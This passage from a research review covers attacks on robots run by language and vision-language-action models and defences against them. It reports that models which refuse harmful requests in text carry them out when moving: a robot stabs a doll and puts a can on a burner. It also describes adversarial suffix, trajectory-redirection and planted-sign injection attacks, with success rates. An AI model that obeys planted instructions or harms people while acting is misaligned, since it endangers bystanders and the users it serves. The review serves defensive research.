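On the physical robot, six of the models refused 18 per cent of 612 trials with gripper control, almost the same as in simulation. Three of them also controlled the joints directly and refused 41 per cent of 252 trials, compared with 31 per cent in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every request in text and GPT-6 Sol had refused 76 per cent, but neither refused any of their 201 physical trials.

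Sun and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. Often the model had misidentified the object, as when GPT-6 Sol took the doll for a bag. In other runs it identified the object correctly but didn't work out the consequences. In the 174 runs where a model agreed to put the can on the burner, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models cite these hazards in text. Three times, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll correctly and stabbed it anyway. Many refusals were also less robust than they seemed. Of the 69 refusals that came before the robot moved towards the doll, 35 were based on the possibility that it was a real baby.

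The study used only one wording per task, and a language model labelled the simulated runs. But *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026), a smaller study with other tasks, had a similar result. GPT-6 Astra controlled a cheap robot arm in three household tasks, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. It attempted the task in all 15 trials and completed it in four. When Grover showed the same model the opening camera images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 times, and it accepted all 15 harmless instructions.

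The difference may come from how the control software prompts the model. At every step, it requested the next movement towards the user's goal and let the model stop only if the goal could not be achieved. Harm came up in just 3 of 464 calls to the model. However, Grover didn't vary the control software, and a direct question about carrying out an instruction invites a judgement about safety.

### Coding agents with a robot arm

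A coding agent is a language model that can write and run programs, open files and read email or web pages. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (November 2026) tested three GPT-6 models that controlled a robot arm through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Their benchmark, ArmedAgent, has 36 tasks in settings such as an office and a laboratory. It counts an outcome as unsafe if a person could get hurt, property is damaged, the robot produces prohibited content or the computer's security fails.

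In some tasks, a well-meaning user asks for something that is unsafe in that particular scene, such as switching on a cooker with an empty pot on it. In others, the user wants to cause harm, or an outsider has planted an instruction in something the agent reads. The table shows the percentage of episodes with an unsafe outcome. For Astra, it also shows the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

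| Model | Well-meaning user | Malicious user | Planted instruction | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 70.6 | 50.0 | 90.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 76.5 | 62.5 | 81.8 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 94.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 94.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 85.7 | 81.8 | 91.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 82.4 | 71.4 | 81.8 | 80.0 |

No model refused a task or asked for confirmation, so every episode without an unsafe outcome was a failed attempt. Astra's unsafe outcomes therefore rose with reasoning effort because it failed less often, not because it was less likely to refuse.

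The percentages are consistent with 17 tasks with a well-meaning user, eight with a malicious user and 11 with a planted instruction, each run once per setting, though one malicious task seems to be missing from the last three rows. Low and medium effort therefore differ by one unsafe outcome, 26 compared with 27. High effort gave 33 out of 35, a clearer difference but still based on few tasks.

Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks on a physical arm with Astra, once each, and all five ended in the harmful outcome. The robot rubbed a bare memory module with a wet tissue, spilled water on another, and drew a Nazi flag, an obscene figure and a line of profanity on a whiteboard. These trials show that the failures can happen on real hardware, but not how often. None injured anyone or was likely to. The paper describes the water task in two ways, once as carrying a cup over the module and once as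 pouring the liquid onto a circuit board. In the second version, the harm is explicit in the request, so the agent wouldn't have needed to notice it in the scene.

The absence of refusals may not hold for other systems, because ArmedAgent tested only OpenAI models, in a single agent framework. In RoboHarm, GPT-6 Sol also refused no instructions on the physical robot, but some models from other developers did, mostly when the target was the doll.

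### Why most VLAs have nothing to refuse with

A typical VLA is trained only to imitate recorded movements, so it does not learn that some instructions call for no movement. The language model inside it may have learned to refuse harmful instructions before this training, but it now outputs movements rather than text.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired safe tasks with dangerous ones that need the same movements, such as handing a baby a toy and handing it a knife. They trained four VLAs on the safe tasks only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones.

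On a physical Franka arm, π0 completed 46.0 per cent of the safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of the dangerous ones, with 100 trials per instruction. In the baby test, which used a soft mannequin, it completed the safe task in 89 per cent of trials and the dangerous one in 82 per cent. The slightly lower rates on dangerous tasks are not evidence of caution. In simulation, π0 completed 33 per cent of the dangerous tasks but came within a moment of completing 61 per cent, and many of those runs failed only because it dropped or misplaced the object.

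A VLA can learn something like refusal. When Chen and colleagues added training recordings of the arm starting to respond to a dangerous instruction and then returning to a safe position, π0 completed only 0.4 per cent of the dangerous tasks on the physical arm. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that look or sound alike, which suggests the model had partly learned to recognise particular instructions instead of danger in general.

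### Tampering with a VLA's command

With no refusal to overcome, someone who attacks a VLA's instruction looks for a wording that produces a movement the user didn't ask for. Three attacks show how the access required can differ:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix (Jones and colleagues) | Adds a string of characters to the command | The weights |
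| Trajectory redirection | A few characters of the command | Many queries and trial runs in the same scene |
| JailWAM | The whole command | Predicted movements, or none if the attacker reuses commands found on another model |

In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (2025), Jones and colleagues adapted a method for jailbreaking chatbots that uses the model's gradients to find characters that make a chosen output more likely. Adding such a string to OpenVLA's command once, at the start of a run, could force a particular action for many steps, even as the camera images changed. Similar strings had little or no effect on SpatialVLA and π0-FAST in the AttackVLA comparison.

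A robot can't complete a task by repeating one action, because it has to reach, grasp, lift and release in the right order. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attack meant to redirect whole tasks. The attacker changes a few characters in the user's command, which must still read like the original and not mention the attacker's goal. For instance, if the user asks for the bowl on the stove, the attack succeeds only if the bowl ends up on the plate.

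The difficulty is again that each movement changes what the camera sees next. Compare the run under the altered command with one that starts from the same scene and achieves the attacker's goal. Let $d_k$ be the distance between the two scenes at step $k$, and $e_k$ the difference between the robot's action and the one that would serve the attacker in that situation. After three steps,

$$d_3 \le c\,\big(e_2 + g\,e_1 + g^2 e_0\big)$$

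Here $c$ limits how strongly an action can change the scene, and $g$ limits how much a difference between two scenes can grow from one step to the next. Longer runs follow the same pattern, so when $g$ is greater than 1, differences early in the run can affect the outcome most. The attacker must therefore judge a wording by the situations it leads to. The search runs promising candidates, adds the resulting images to its data and scores the candidates again, much as DAgger collects examples of a policy's own mistakes.

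In LIBERO, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against seven of nine VLAs. The rate was 97.5 per cent for π0.5 and 82.8 per cent for VLA-0, the most resistant model. The successful commands differed from the originals by three or four characters on average. When the researchers restored π0.5's internal signals for the altered destination word to their normal values, its first movements no longer served the attacker's goal, while restoring the signals for other words had little effect.

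These rates come from conditions that favoured the attacker. Puthumanaillam and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot could do both the user's task and the attacker's task when told to directly. They also kept the starting scene fixed while they searched, so the results don't show that the same misspelling would still work if someone moved the bowl. The attack also worked on a physical SO-100 arm, where success at the original tasks fell sharply.

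The 95.6 per cent result for π0-FAST seems at odds with that model's resistance to adversarial strings. One possible reason is that those strings were meant to keep the arm still, whereas redirection switches the model to another task it already knows.

In *JailWAM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attack a robot model with instructions that need not look normal. A language model writes instructions that describe dangerous movements, and a second model screens the movements that the robot model predicts in response. The researchers then run the most promising instructions in simulation. They count an attack as successful if the arm swings wildly or hits something, but also if it only gets stuck or repeats itself.

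On LingBot-VA, a world action model, 84.2 per cent of runs met that definition, compared with 1.6 per cent under normal instructions. The rate was 23.0 per cent for X-WAM, another world action model, and 5.0 per cent for π0.5. Instructions found on LingBot-VA also worked in 46.5 per cent of runs on Cosmos Policy, without any access to that model. In all of those runs, the robot got stuck or otherwise failed to move properly, with no wild swings or collisions.

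The word "jailbreak" probably overstates these results. The comparison attacks kept the original task in the instruction and added random characters or a standard jailbreak text, while JailWAM replaced the task with a description of unusual movements. A robot might also get stuck on a harmless instruction unlike anything in its training, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that. The screening also matters, because only 23 of 100 unscreened instructions led to unsafe behaviour in a separate test. All of these runs were in simulation.

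### A failure of alignment or ordinary misuse

One view is that a robot that obeys a malicious owner is a misused tool, like a kitchen knife, and shouldn't be expected to refuse, because the owner could often cause the same harm by hand. Refusal can also prevent helpful actions. For example, a robot that won't push against a person can't help someone sit up. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) describes two case studies in which safeguards against harmful force also reduced helpful contact with people's bodies.

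Robey and colleagues argue that robots run by language models are "fundamentally unaligned" because even thinly disguised requests succeed, though they accept that harm depends on context, since walking forward is harmless unless somebody is in the way. A robot can also harm people who never agreed to its orders. In a shared home, for example, the person giving the orders may be an abuser. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* describes tests based partly on FBI reports of stalking and other abuse through technology. Every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

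In the RoboHarm results, the model refuses a request when it answers in words but doesn't refuse when it answers with movements. The user's authority and the request are the same in both cases, so misuse can't explain the difference. This is a failure of alignment, at least where the model identifies the objects correctly. Where it mistakes a doll for a bag, the error is in its vision, and better safety training alone wouldn't correct it. Misuse also doesn't describe the ArmedAgent tasks in which a well-meaning user overlooks a danger.

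Most VLAs were never trained to refuse harmful instructions. An owner who orders a VLA to do harm is misusing it, although its developer could have trained it to refuse. If someone else alters the owner's command, the owner is a victim of tampering, as in an attack that uses an adversarial patch or a backdoor.

The law hasn't settled who is responsible when a robot acts on a harmful or manipulated instruction. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* lists the user, the robot's maker and the model's developer as possibilities, and notes that existing product-liability and consumer law is untested in such cases. It recommends safety layers that work even when the model is wrong, such as protected zones around people.

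## Instructions planted in the robot's surroundings

An attacker who can't alter the user's command can place another instruction where the robot's camera will capture it, which is a form of indirect prompt injection. The studies below tested language-model planners and similar models that output their chosen actions in words. None tested a VLA that outputs movements directly.

### How a note becomes an order

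Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the output of such a model as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

where $I$ is the camera image and $p$ is the text prompt, which contains the user's command. The functions $f_v$ and $f_t$ convert the image and the prompt into the same kind of internal representation, and the language model $f_l$ combines them. If the image shows a sheet of paper with a sentence on it, the meaning of that sentence reaches $f_l$ together with the command. Nothing in the image reliably shows who wrote the note or whether that person may give the robot orders.

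A note misleads the model through the meaning of its words, unlike an adversarial patch, which is a pattern of pixels with no message. Burbano and colleagues found that signs improved using an open model's weights worked no better than signs from a search that used only the model's answers. They also found examples of signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English that misled a driving model.

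An ordinary adversarial patch, made for comparison and aimed at a drone choosing a landing site, succeeded in 10 per cent of cases when it covered 5.5 per cent of the image and in 40 per cent when it covered 64 per cent. The comparison is rough because the patch was tested on LLaVA, an older open model, and the signs were tested on other models.

### Signs for drones and cars

Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on three tasks. A drone had to land on an empty roof instead of a crowded one, a car had to choose a safe action in traffic, and a second drone had to find a particular police car. The researchers designed each sign by having a language model propose short wordings, then searching for the wording and colours that worked on many views of the scene. The attacker needs to query the target model and know its task prompt.

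The image sets for the three tasks totaled more than a hundred images. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the attacker's goal. For these tasks, it covers only images not used in the search.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Finding the police car | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
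| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Small robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Small robotic car, sign beside the route | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

InternVL often made the attacker's choice even without a sign, so on the driving task the sign raised the rate of that choice by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was more vulnerable, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better ability to read text.

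The last two rows come from a physical test with printed signs. A second vehicle blocked the robotic car's path, so the correct decision was to stop. The rates appear to count the model's decisions on photographs from the car's camera, not actual collisions. In one case, GPT-4o noted that the car could hit something if it moved forward, then told it to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe.

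In simulated flights with no sign present, the drone always chose the clear roof over the debris-strewn one. When a sign called the debris-strewn roof safe, the drone went there in 92 per cent of runs, even though its height and viewing angle kept changing.

Simple signs often failed. Two plainly worded signs didn't make the driving model move while pedestrians were crossing, but one of them worked in different colours. On the landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen wordings in plain colours succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent when the search also chose the colours. A poor wording in optimised colours succeeded only 6.3 per cent of the time. Signs designed for a single view succeeded 84.4 per cent of the time on that view but 48.4 per cent on new images.

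### Notes beside a robot arm

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, used ordinary printed notes without optimising them. They took overhead photographs of a robot arm's table holding fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked a model where to put a fruit. They ran 5,670 trials, ten for each combination of three models, three table layouts, three versions of the command and 21 notes (20 hostile and one harmless greeting). The arm never moved, so the results cover only the plan.

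The greeting never produced an outcome that an attacker wanted. For the hostile notes, these are the success rates in per cent, averaged over the three commands:

| What the note does | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels a basket or a spot on the table | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| States a different sorting rule | 6.7 | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| Contradicts the command | 29.1 | 34.9 | 7.3 |
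| Poses as a system, operator or safety notice | 72.2 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| All hostile notes | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |

Notes with a different sorting rule succeeded only when the user's command also stated a rule, and Gemini then followed them in 38 per cent of trials. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite, so a more detailed command can make the planner easier to mislead.

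They also checked whether the model's short explanation mentioned the note. In 99.9 per cent of successful attacks it did, so the success rate is almost exactly a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{mention}) \times P(\text{obey} \mid \text{mention})$$

For GPT-4o this is $0.351 \times 0.767$, or 27 per cent, and for Qwen $0.242 \times 0.207$, or 5 per cent. Qwen mentioned the notes less often and obeyed a much smaller share of those it mentioned. Samarakoon and colleagues treat how often a model mentions the notes as a measure of attention, but a model could read a note, dismiss it and leave it out of a one-line explanation.

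### Harmful orders on walls and tables

Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, tested whether text in a room can make a planner accept harmful instructions, such as injuring a person or an animal, breaking things or invading someone's privacy. They wrote 3,957 such instructions for 544 scenes in a household simulator and used language models to reword each one until it was short and persuasive. GPT-4o then judged whether the target model's response was harmful. The attack's success rates were 75 per cent for Qwen3-VL-Plus, 59 for GPT-4o, 56 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 32 for DeepSeek-VL2, 30 for GLM-4.5 and 21 for Claude 3.5.

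The high rate for Qwen3-VL-Plus seems at odds with the 5 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B in the basket tests, but both the models and the test conditions differ. Li and colleagues define the attack as one in which the user has given no command, so the text on the wall does not compete with one. They also refined the wording on another Qwen model, which probably made it more effective against Qwen3-VL-Plus.

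In what appear to be tests on Qwen3-VL-Plus, harmful requests in their original wording succeeded 29 per cent of the time as direct prompts from the user and 57 per cent as text in the scene. This fits the earlier evidence that safety training covers users' written requests better than other forms of input.

Text in the scene can also cause models to fail at planning harmless tasks. Across 1,632 such tasks, it reduced GPT-4o's planning success from 53 to 13 per cent and Claude's from 22 to 14 per cent.

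Li and colleagues pasted the text into the simulator's images, so these rates don't account for glare, a sharp viewing angle or poor handwriting. A text-recognition program could read 91.4 per cent of the pasted instructions. The attacks succeeded almost equally often whether the text was on the ground, a table, a wall or the camera lens. Qwen3Guard, a safety filter, lowered the success rate from 75 to 52 per cent.

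### Text that bypasses the camera

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) added the planted text directly to the planner's list of observations, as if the robot had read a notice, instead of putting it in an image. Their success rates are therefore upper bounds for attacks with a real sign, which the robot might misread or never see. All 252 runs used GPT-4o-mini in a simulated kitchen, and most conditions had only five runs.

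With a single robot, a plain order to break a mug and an egg led the robot to carry out 20 per cent of the attacker's actions, compared with 70 per cent for a false notice that both were contaminated. The planner performed poorly on longer goals. Across three wordings of the text, success averaged 63 per cent for breaking the two objects but 15 per cent for a four-step sequence that ended with a knife in a closed microwave.

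Several robots can share one planner, which reads all their observations in a single prompt and writes an action for each. When Nagaraja and colleagues gave the false notice only to the first of two robots, the second took part in the attack in all five runs, but the first never took part when only the second received the notice. They attribute this to prompt order, arguing that the planner has already chosen the first robot's action by the time it reads the second robot's text. But a language model receives the whole prompt before it writes any action. The planner may instead tend to give extra jobs to robots lower on the list, which would also explain why the second robot did most of the damage when both received the notice.

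Calling the model separately for each robot stopped this spread. In a repeat of the first test, the second robot took part in three of five runs with a shared call and in none with separate calls. The robot that had received the notice still acted on it.

Planted text doesn't have to be an order. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, changed facts in the written description of the scene that a planner works from, such as where an object is or what it can be used for. They tested three newer models in three simulated environments, counting only tasks that the robot could complete without an attack:

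| Model | Plan adopts the attacker's goal (%) | Robot achieves it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.1 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97.0 | 47.8 |

About half of the attacks on planning did not produce the intended physical outcome, often because the plan was poor or an object was out of reach. Samarakoon's and Li's results cover only the plan, so they may overstate how often a robot would complete the attacker's task.

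False facts were sometimes much more effective than commands. In the household simulator, Qwen-3.6-Plus adopted the attacker's goal in 5.8 per cent of cases when the planted text was a command and in every case when it was a false fact. GPT-5.6-luna did so in 6.7 per cent of cases with commands and 47.6 per cent with false facts. Newer models may be becoming less likely to follow commands in their surroundings while still treating descriptions as true, though the GPT-6 models in ArmedAgent also followed many planted commands.

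This attacker must corrupt the robot's internal description of the scene, which is harder than putting up a notice. Liu and colleagues also made a humanoid robot leave its route and walk towards a computer, but they wrote the scene description by hand because the robot's planner received no images.

### Which signs to obey

The simplest defence is to cover all text in the image before it reaches the planner. When Samarakoon and colleagues did this, none of the 5,400 attacks succeeded, and performance on the sorting task didn't drop. But sorting fruit doesn't require reading, and the same defence would also hide text that matters in other tasks, such as a "wet paint, do not touch" sign, a medicine label or a road closure notice.

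In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this problem trust boundary confusion. They built tests for robots and image-editing software in which some signs should change the plan and others shouldn't. They count a sign as obeyed if the new plan is closer to the sign's instruction than to the user's.

Their remedy divides the work into three calls to the same model. The first lists every sign and symbol in the image. The second compares them with the user's command and judges them helpful or misleading. The third makes the plan. If the verdict is "helpful", it follows the sign and sets the command aside, and if the verdict is "misleading", it ignores the sign. These are the percentages of signs obeyed before and after:

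| Model | Misleading, before | Helpful, before | Misleading, after | Helpful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 65.0 | 0.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5 | 45.3 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 90.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 |

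Before the change, GPT-5 was safe from misleading signs mainly because it ignored nearly all signs, including the useful ones. A filter that removed every embedded instruction had the same fault. In tests with this filter, GPT-4o followed neither useful nor misleading signs. Both new steps, listing the signs and judging them, are needed. When Gemini only listed the signs, it followed 36 per cent of the misleading ones.

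The table probably describes image editing more than robots, because the judge's accuracy scores published with it are all multiples of 0.4 per cent, which fits the 250 image-editing tests but not the 100 robot tests. However, Chang and colleagues report that, across both settings, models followed only 2.5 per cent of misleading signs on average after the remedy, and most models followed more than 95 per cent of helpful ones.

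On a physical arm, GPT-4o planned to put a toy rabbit in a box despite a handwritten warning about wet paint. With the remedy, it warned the user instead. This is a single demonstration, and the remedy's two extra calls would slow down a robot that has to react quickly.

### A plausible false warning

The robot tests leave out the hardest case. The helpful signs were all warnings or restrictions, such as a notice that a microwave was out of use, while the misleading signs told the robot to do something harmful or unrelated. A judge could therefore do well by trusting every warning and rejecting every other instruction.

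Suppose somebody puts a wet-paint sign on a dry table. The first call copies the sign correctly. The second probably judges it "helpful", because the warning is sensible, concerns the task, and isn't contradicted by anything in the image, so the robot abandons the user's job. The remedy did reject a false sign in a drone-landing example, but there the image contradicted the sign, which called a roof safe while people were visibly standing on it. Chang and colleagues accept that official-sounding wording may sway the second call and that attackers could adapt to the remedy.

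Results from the other studies also suggest that robots would act on false warnings. One of Samarakoon and colleagues' most effective notes falsely said that the correct basket was out of service. It succeeded in 89 per cent of trials on GPT-4o and 82 per cent on Gemini, but only 3 per cent on Qwen. GPT-4o followed the note in every trial with the most detailed command, even when instructed to ignore text in the scene.

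Samarakoon and colleagues also had the model check its own plan against the user's command in a second call. This reduced successful attacks on Gemini to 2.9 per cent, or about 52 of 1,800 trials, mostly in trials with two notes that contained false reports of a fault or a safety rule. If all 52 came from those two notes, the check missed 29 per cent of the 180 trials that used them. Chang's judge may do worse, because it is allowed to prioritize a sign over the user's command.

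Nagaraja and colleagues found that a false warning could influence the second robot despite their separate calls. After eleven other texts had failed to make the robot do anything harmful, they tried one claiming that an egg was contaminating the food it was carrying. This text reached the robot through the planner's shared memory. The robot cited the contamination in its stated reasons in four of five runs, and in one it broke the egg after finishing its own task.

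Obeying a false warning often does less harm than ignoring a true one, since an unfinished job matters less than a ruined table. That doesn't hold for a robot delivering urgent medicine, a drone that must land, or a warning that demands an action, like the one about the egg. A robot could obey signs that forbid actions and ignore signs that demand them, but it would then ignore a genuine detour sign.

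Knowing who wrote a sign would help more than judging its wording. Burbano and colleagues point out that a smart speaker could accept commands only from members of its household, but that this approach fails on public streets, where a self-driving car may need to follow a sign held by a stranger directing traffic.

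## Defences in the model and at its input

A defence against patches and backdoors has to keep altered pixels from changing the robot's movement, or detect that a trigger has taken effect. Knowing who wrote a sign doesn't help, because neither attack works by giving the model an order. Researchers first tried methods borrowed from image classifiers and chatbots, but these worked poorly.

### Filters and repairs that failed

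Compressing a camera image or adding noise to it destroys fine pixel patterns, but a backdoor's trigger is usually a solid shape that stays recognisable. BadVLA tested both defences against its own attack. The attack's success rate was 98.8 per cent with no defence, 97.7 per cent under the heaviest compression and 94.1 per cent under the strongest noise. That noise also lowered success on clean tasks from 95.8 to 91.3 per cent.

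In AttackVLA, Li and colleagues tested defences against BackdoorVLA, whose trigger combines an object and a word. These are the average rates at which OpenVLA carried out the attacker's sequence, in per cent:

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 75.35 |
| Random noise on the image | 75.63 |
| Random changes to the instruction | 75.63 |
| A language model that screens instructions | 54.67 |
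| Image noise and screening together | 55.95 |
| A protective sentence added to the instruction | 0.00 |

The screening model stopped just over a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The protective sentence, which told OpenVLA to perform only normal tasks, stopped all of them, but the robot then completed none of its ordinary tasks. OpenVLA learned from short commands, so an instruction that mixes a rule with a task was probably too unlike its training data. A robot that does nothing would also block every attack, so a defence's effect on attacks means little without its effect on ordinary tasks.

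Changing the weights of a poisoned model worked little better. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reset the 20 per cent of modules that differed most from the clean model the poisoned one started from. BadVLA's trigger still cut the robot's normal success rate by 99.9 per cent. For INFUSE, the backdoor that Zhou, Wei and colleagues designed to survive fine-tuning, the reduction fell from 100 to 60.1 per cent on average, but was still 98.9 per cent on the Goal suite. After pruning, which deletes suspicious parts of the network, a model backdoored with INFUSE failed all 500 runs without the trigger on the Spatial suite.

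In tests by Zhou, Wei and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean data removed most of BadVLA's effect. But when BadVLA's developers retrained poisoned models on a different LIBERO suite, the attack success rate stayed between 71 and 100 per cent. The results may differ because the two groups trained for different lengths of time.

### Training on patches

A patch exploits what the visual encoder has learned, so Xu and colleagues retrain the encoder. They run their patch search alongside the training and paste each intermediate patch into ordinary robot images. If $E_0$ is the original encoder, $E_\theta$ the one in training, $v$ a clean image and $v'$ the same image with a patch, the training reduces two distances:

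$$D\big(E_\theta(v'),\,E_0(v)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad D\big(E_\theta(v),\,E_0(v)\big)$$

The first makes the encoder's output for a patched image resemble its original output for the clean image. The second keeps its output for clean images close to the original, so the rest of the model, which doesn't change, can still use it. The search for a patch restarts from random pixels at regular intervals, because the encoder might otherwise learn to ignore only one patch.

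Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of this training in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed before and after it. For OpenVLA-OFT, both cameras had a patch in view. The last column gives the results for new patches that the researchers made specifically to attack the retrained model.

| Model and suite | Clean, before | Clean, after | Patched, before | Patched, after | New patches |
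|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2 | 96.4 | 22.2 | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2 | 92.6 | 10.0 | 85.2 | 43.8 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2 | 77.2 | 0.0 | 60.4 | – |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8 | 51.0 | 0.0 | 27.6 | – |
| π0, Goal | 93.8 | 92.2 | 49.6 | 89.4 | – |
| π0, Long | 81.0 | 78.6 | 32.8 | 72.6 | – |

The training lowered the model's success rate on clean tasks by less than three percentage points. But an attacker who knew the retrained model could still cut its success rate on the Long suite from 85.2 to 43.8 per cent.

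Protection against other kinds of patch is uneven. Xu and colleagues report that their training also made OpenVLA more resistant to Wang and colleagues' untargeted patches. The training hardly helped against AGSD, a newer attack that disrupts the model's attention. Under AGSD, the retrained OpenVLA completed 2.8 per cent of Goal tasks and 1.0 per cent of Long tasks. Another training method, SARF, raised these figures to 73.0 and 43.2 per cent. However, SARF and AGSD come from the same paper, so this result doesn't show how well SARF would work against an attack its designers hadn't considered.

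Retraining takes 50,000 steps for each policy. To avoid repeating it, Zhang and colleagues subtract the encoder's original weights from its retrained weights and add the difference to a policy for other tasks. A single difference learned on the Spatial suite raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under patch attacks from 22.2 to 87.2 per cent on the Goal suite and from 10.0 to 68.6 per cent on the Long suite.

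Averaging two such updates, from the Spatial and Object suites, gave worse results (76.6 and 62.0 per cent). The two updates pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancelled. Their average had a length of 7.8, while the original updates had a mean length of 10.6. The researchers therefore keep the direction of the average $\bar\Delta$ but restore the mean length $r$:

$$\Delta = r\,\frac{\bar\Delta}{\|\bar\Delta\|}$$

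With this correction, success under patches reached 95.4 per cent on Goal and 79.4 per cent on Long, close to the results of full retraining. The clean success rates were 97.2 and 92.4 per cent. Doubling the average instead reduced them to 86.4 and 76.8 per cent. Even with the correction, clean success fell more for π0, from 81.0 to 75.8 per cent on Long. The weakness to AGSD also carried over, and OpenVLA's success rates under it were 2.0 and 0.8 per cent.

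On a physical PiPER arm run by π0, a printed patch lowered average success over four tasks from 68.0 to 20.3 per cent. Retraining the visual encoder raised it to 48.5 per cent and the transferred update to 45.8 per cent, with 100 trials per task and condition. The researchers report no success rate for the defended arm without the patch, and they adapted the attack to the defence only in simulation. Retraining the encoder can't stop attacks through the instruction or joint readings, which don't pass through it.

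### A guarantee against small patches

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against patches that nobody has invented yet. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that holds for any patch up to a fixed size, even if the attacker knows the defence.

The system covers parts of the image with masks, which are squares filled with a fixed value. It doesn't know where a patch might be, so it uses many overlapping masks. If each mask is $M$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks are $s$ pixels apart, at least one of them completely covers any patch of width $P$, as long as

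$$P \le M - s + 1$$

For example, masks 75 pixels wide, placed every 38 pixels, cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide, a size used in some of the tests. A patch of that size takes up about 3 per cent of the 224-pixel-wide image that OpenVLA receives.

The system applies one mask to the image, and the model predicts an action. The system then adds each possible second mask in turn and checks whether the new predictions agree with the first. If they all do, the robot carries out the first prediction. One of the second masks must cover the patch, so at least one of the agreeing predictions came from an image in which the patch was completely hidden.

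Suppose there are three masks, and the third covers the patch. The numbers below are invented predictions for one component of the action, on a scale from −1 to 1. The system divides each difference by the largest possible error from the first prediction, as in normalised action discrepancy. The tolerance is 0.03.

| First mask | Prediction | With mask 1 | With mask 2 | With mask 3 | Largest difference | Result |
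|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.40/1.60 = 0.25 | Reject |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.36/1.58 = 0.23 | Reject |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02/1.20 = 0.02 | Accept |

The robot therefore moves by 0.20. A weaker patch might change the first row to 0.23, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.20. The largest difference would then be 0.03/1.23, or 0.024, and the system would accept 0.23 even though the patch was still in view. This meets the proof's definition of safe, because 0.23 is within the tolerance of a prediction that the patch could not have influenced.

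A real action has several components, and some pairs of masks hide more of the scene than others. Lu and colleagues therefore average over the components and set a separate tolerance for each pair, based on how much the predictions differ in clean runs. A run receives a certificate only if every decision in it passes. When no mask passes, the robot carries out the action with the smallest disagreement and keeps moving, but the run loses its certificate.

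A certificate doesn't prove that the robot will complete its task, because small errors can add up. In the example, the tolerance allows an error of 0.036 around the value 0.20. If a value of 1 moves the gripper 2 centimetres, that error is 0.7 millimetres per action, or 2.9 centimetres after 40 actions in the same direction. To guarantee success, the researchers must also assume that the robot completes the task whenever all its actions stay within tolerance.

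A looser overall tolerance would certify more runs but prove less about each. The setting in the main tests guarantees only that at least half of all clean runs will be certified. These are the average results under attack in LIBERO, in per cent. The texture attack covers an object's surface with an adversarial pattern.

| Model | Patch, success | Patch, certified success | Texture, success | Texture, certified success |
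|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.00 | 82.50 | 70.25 | 56.25 |
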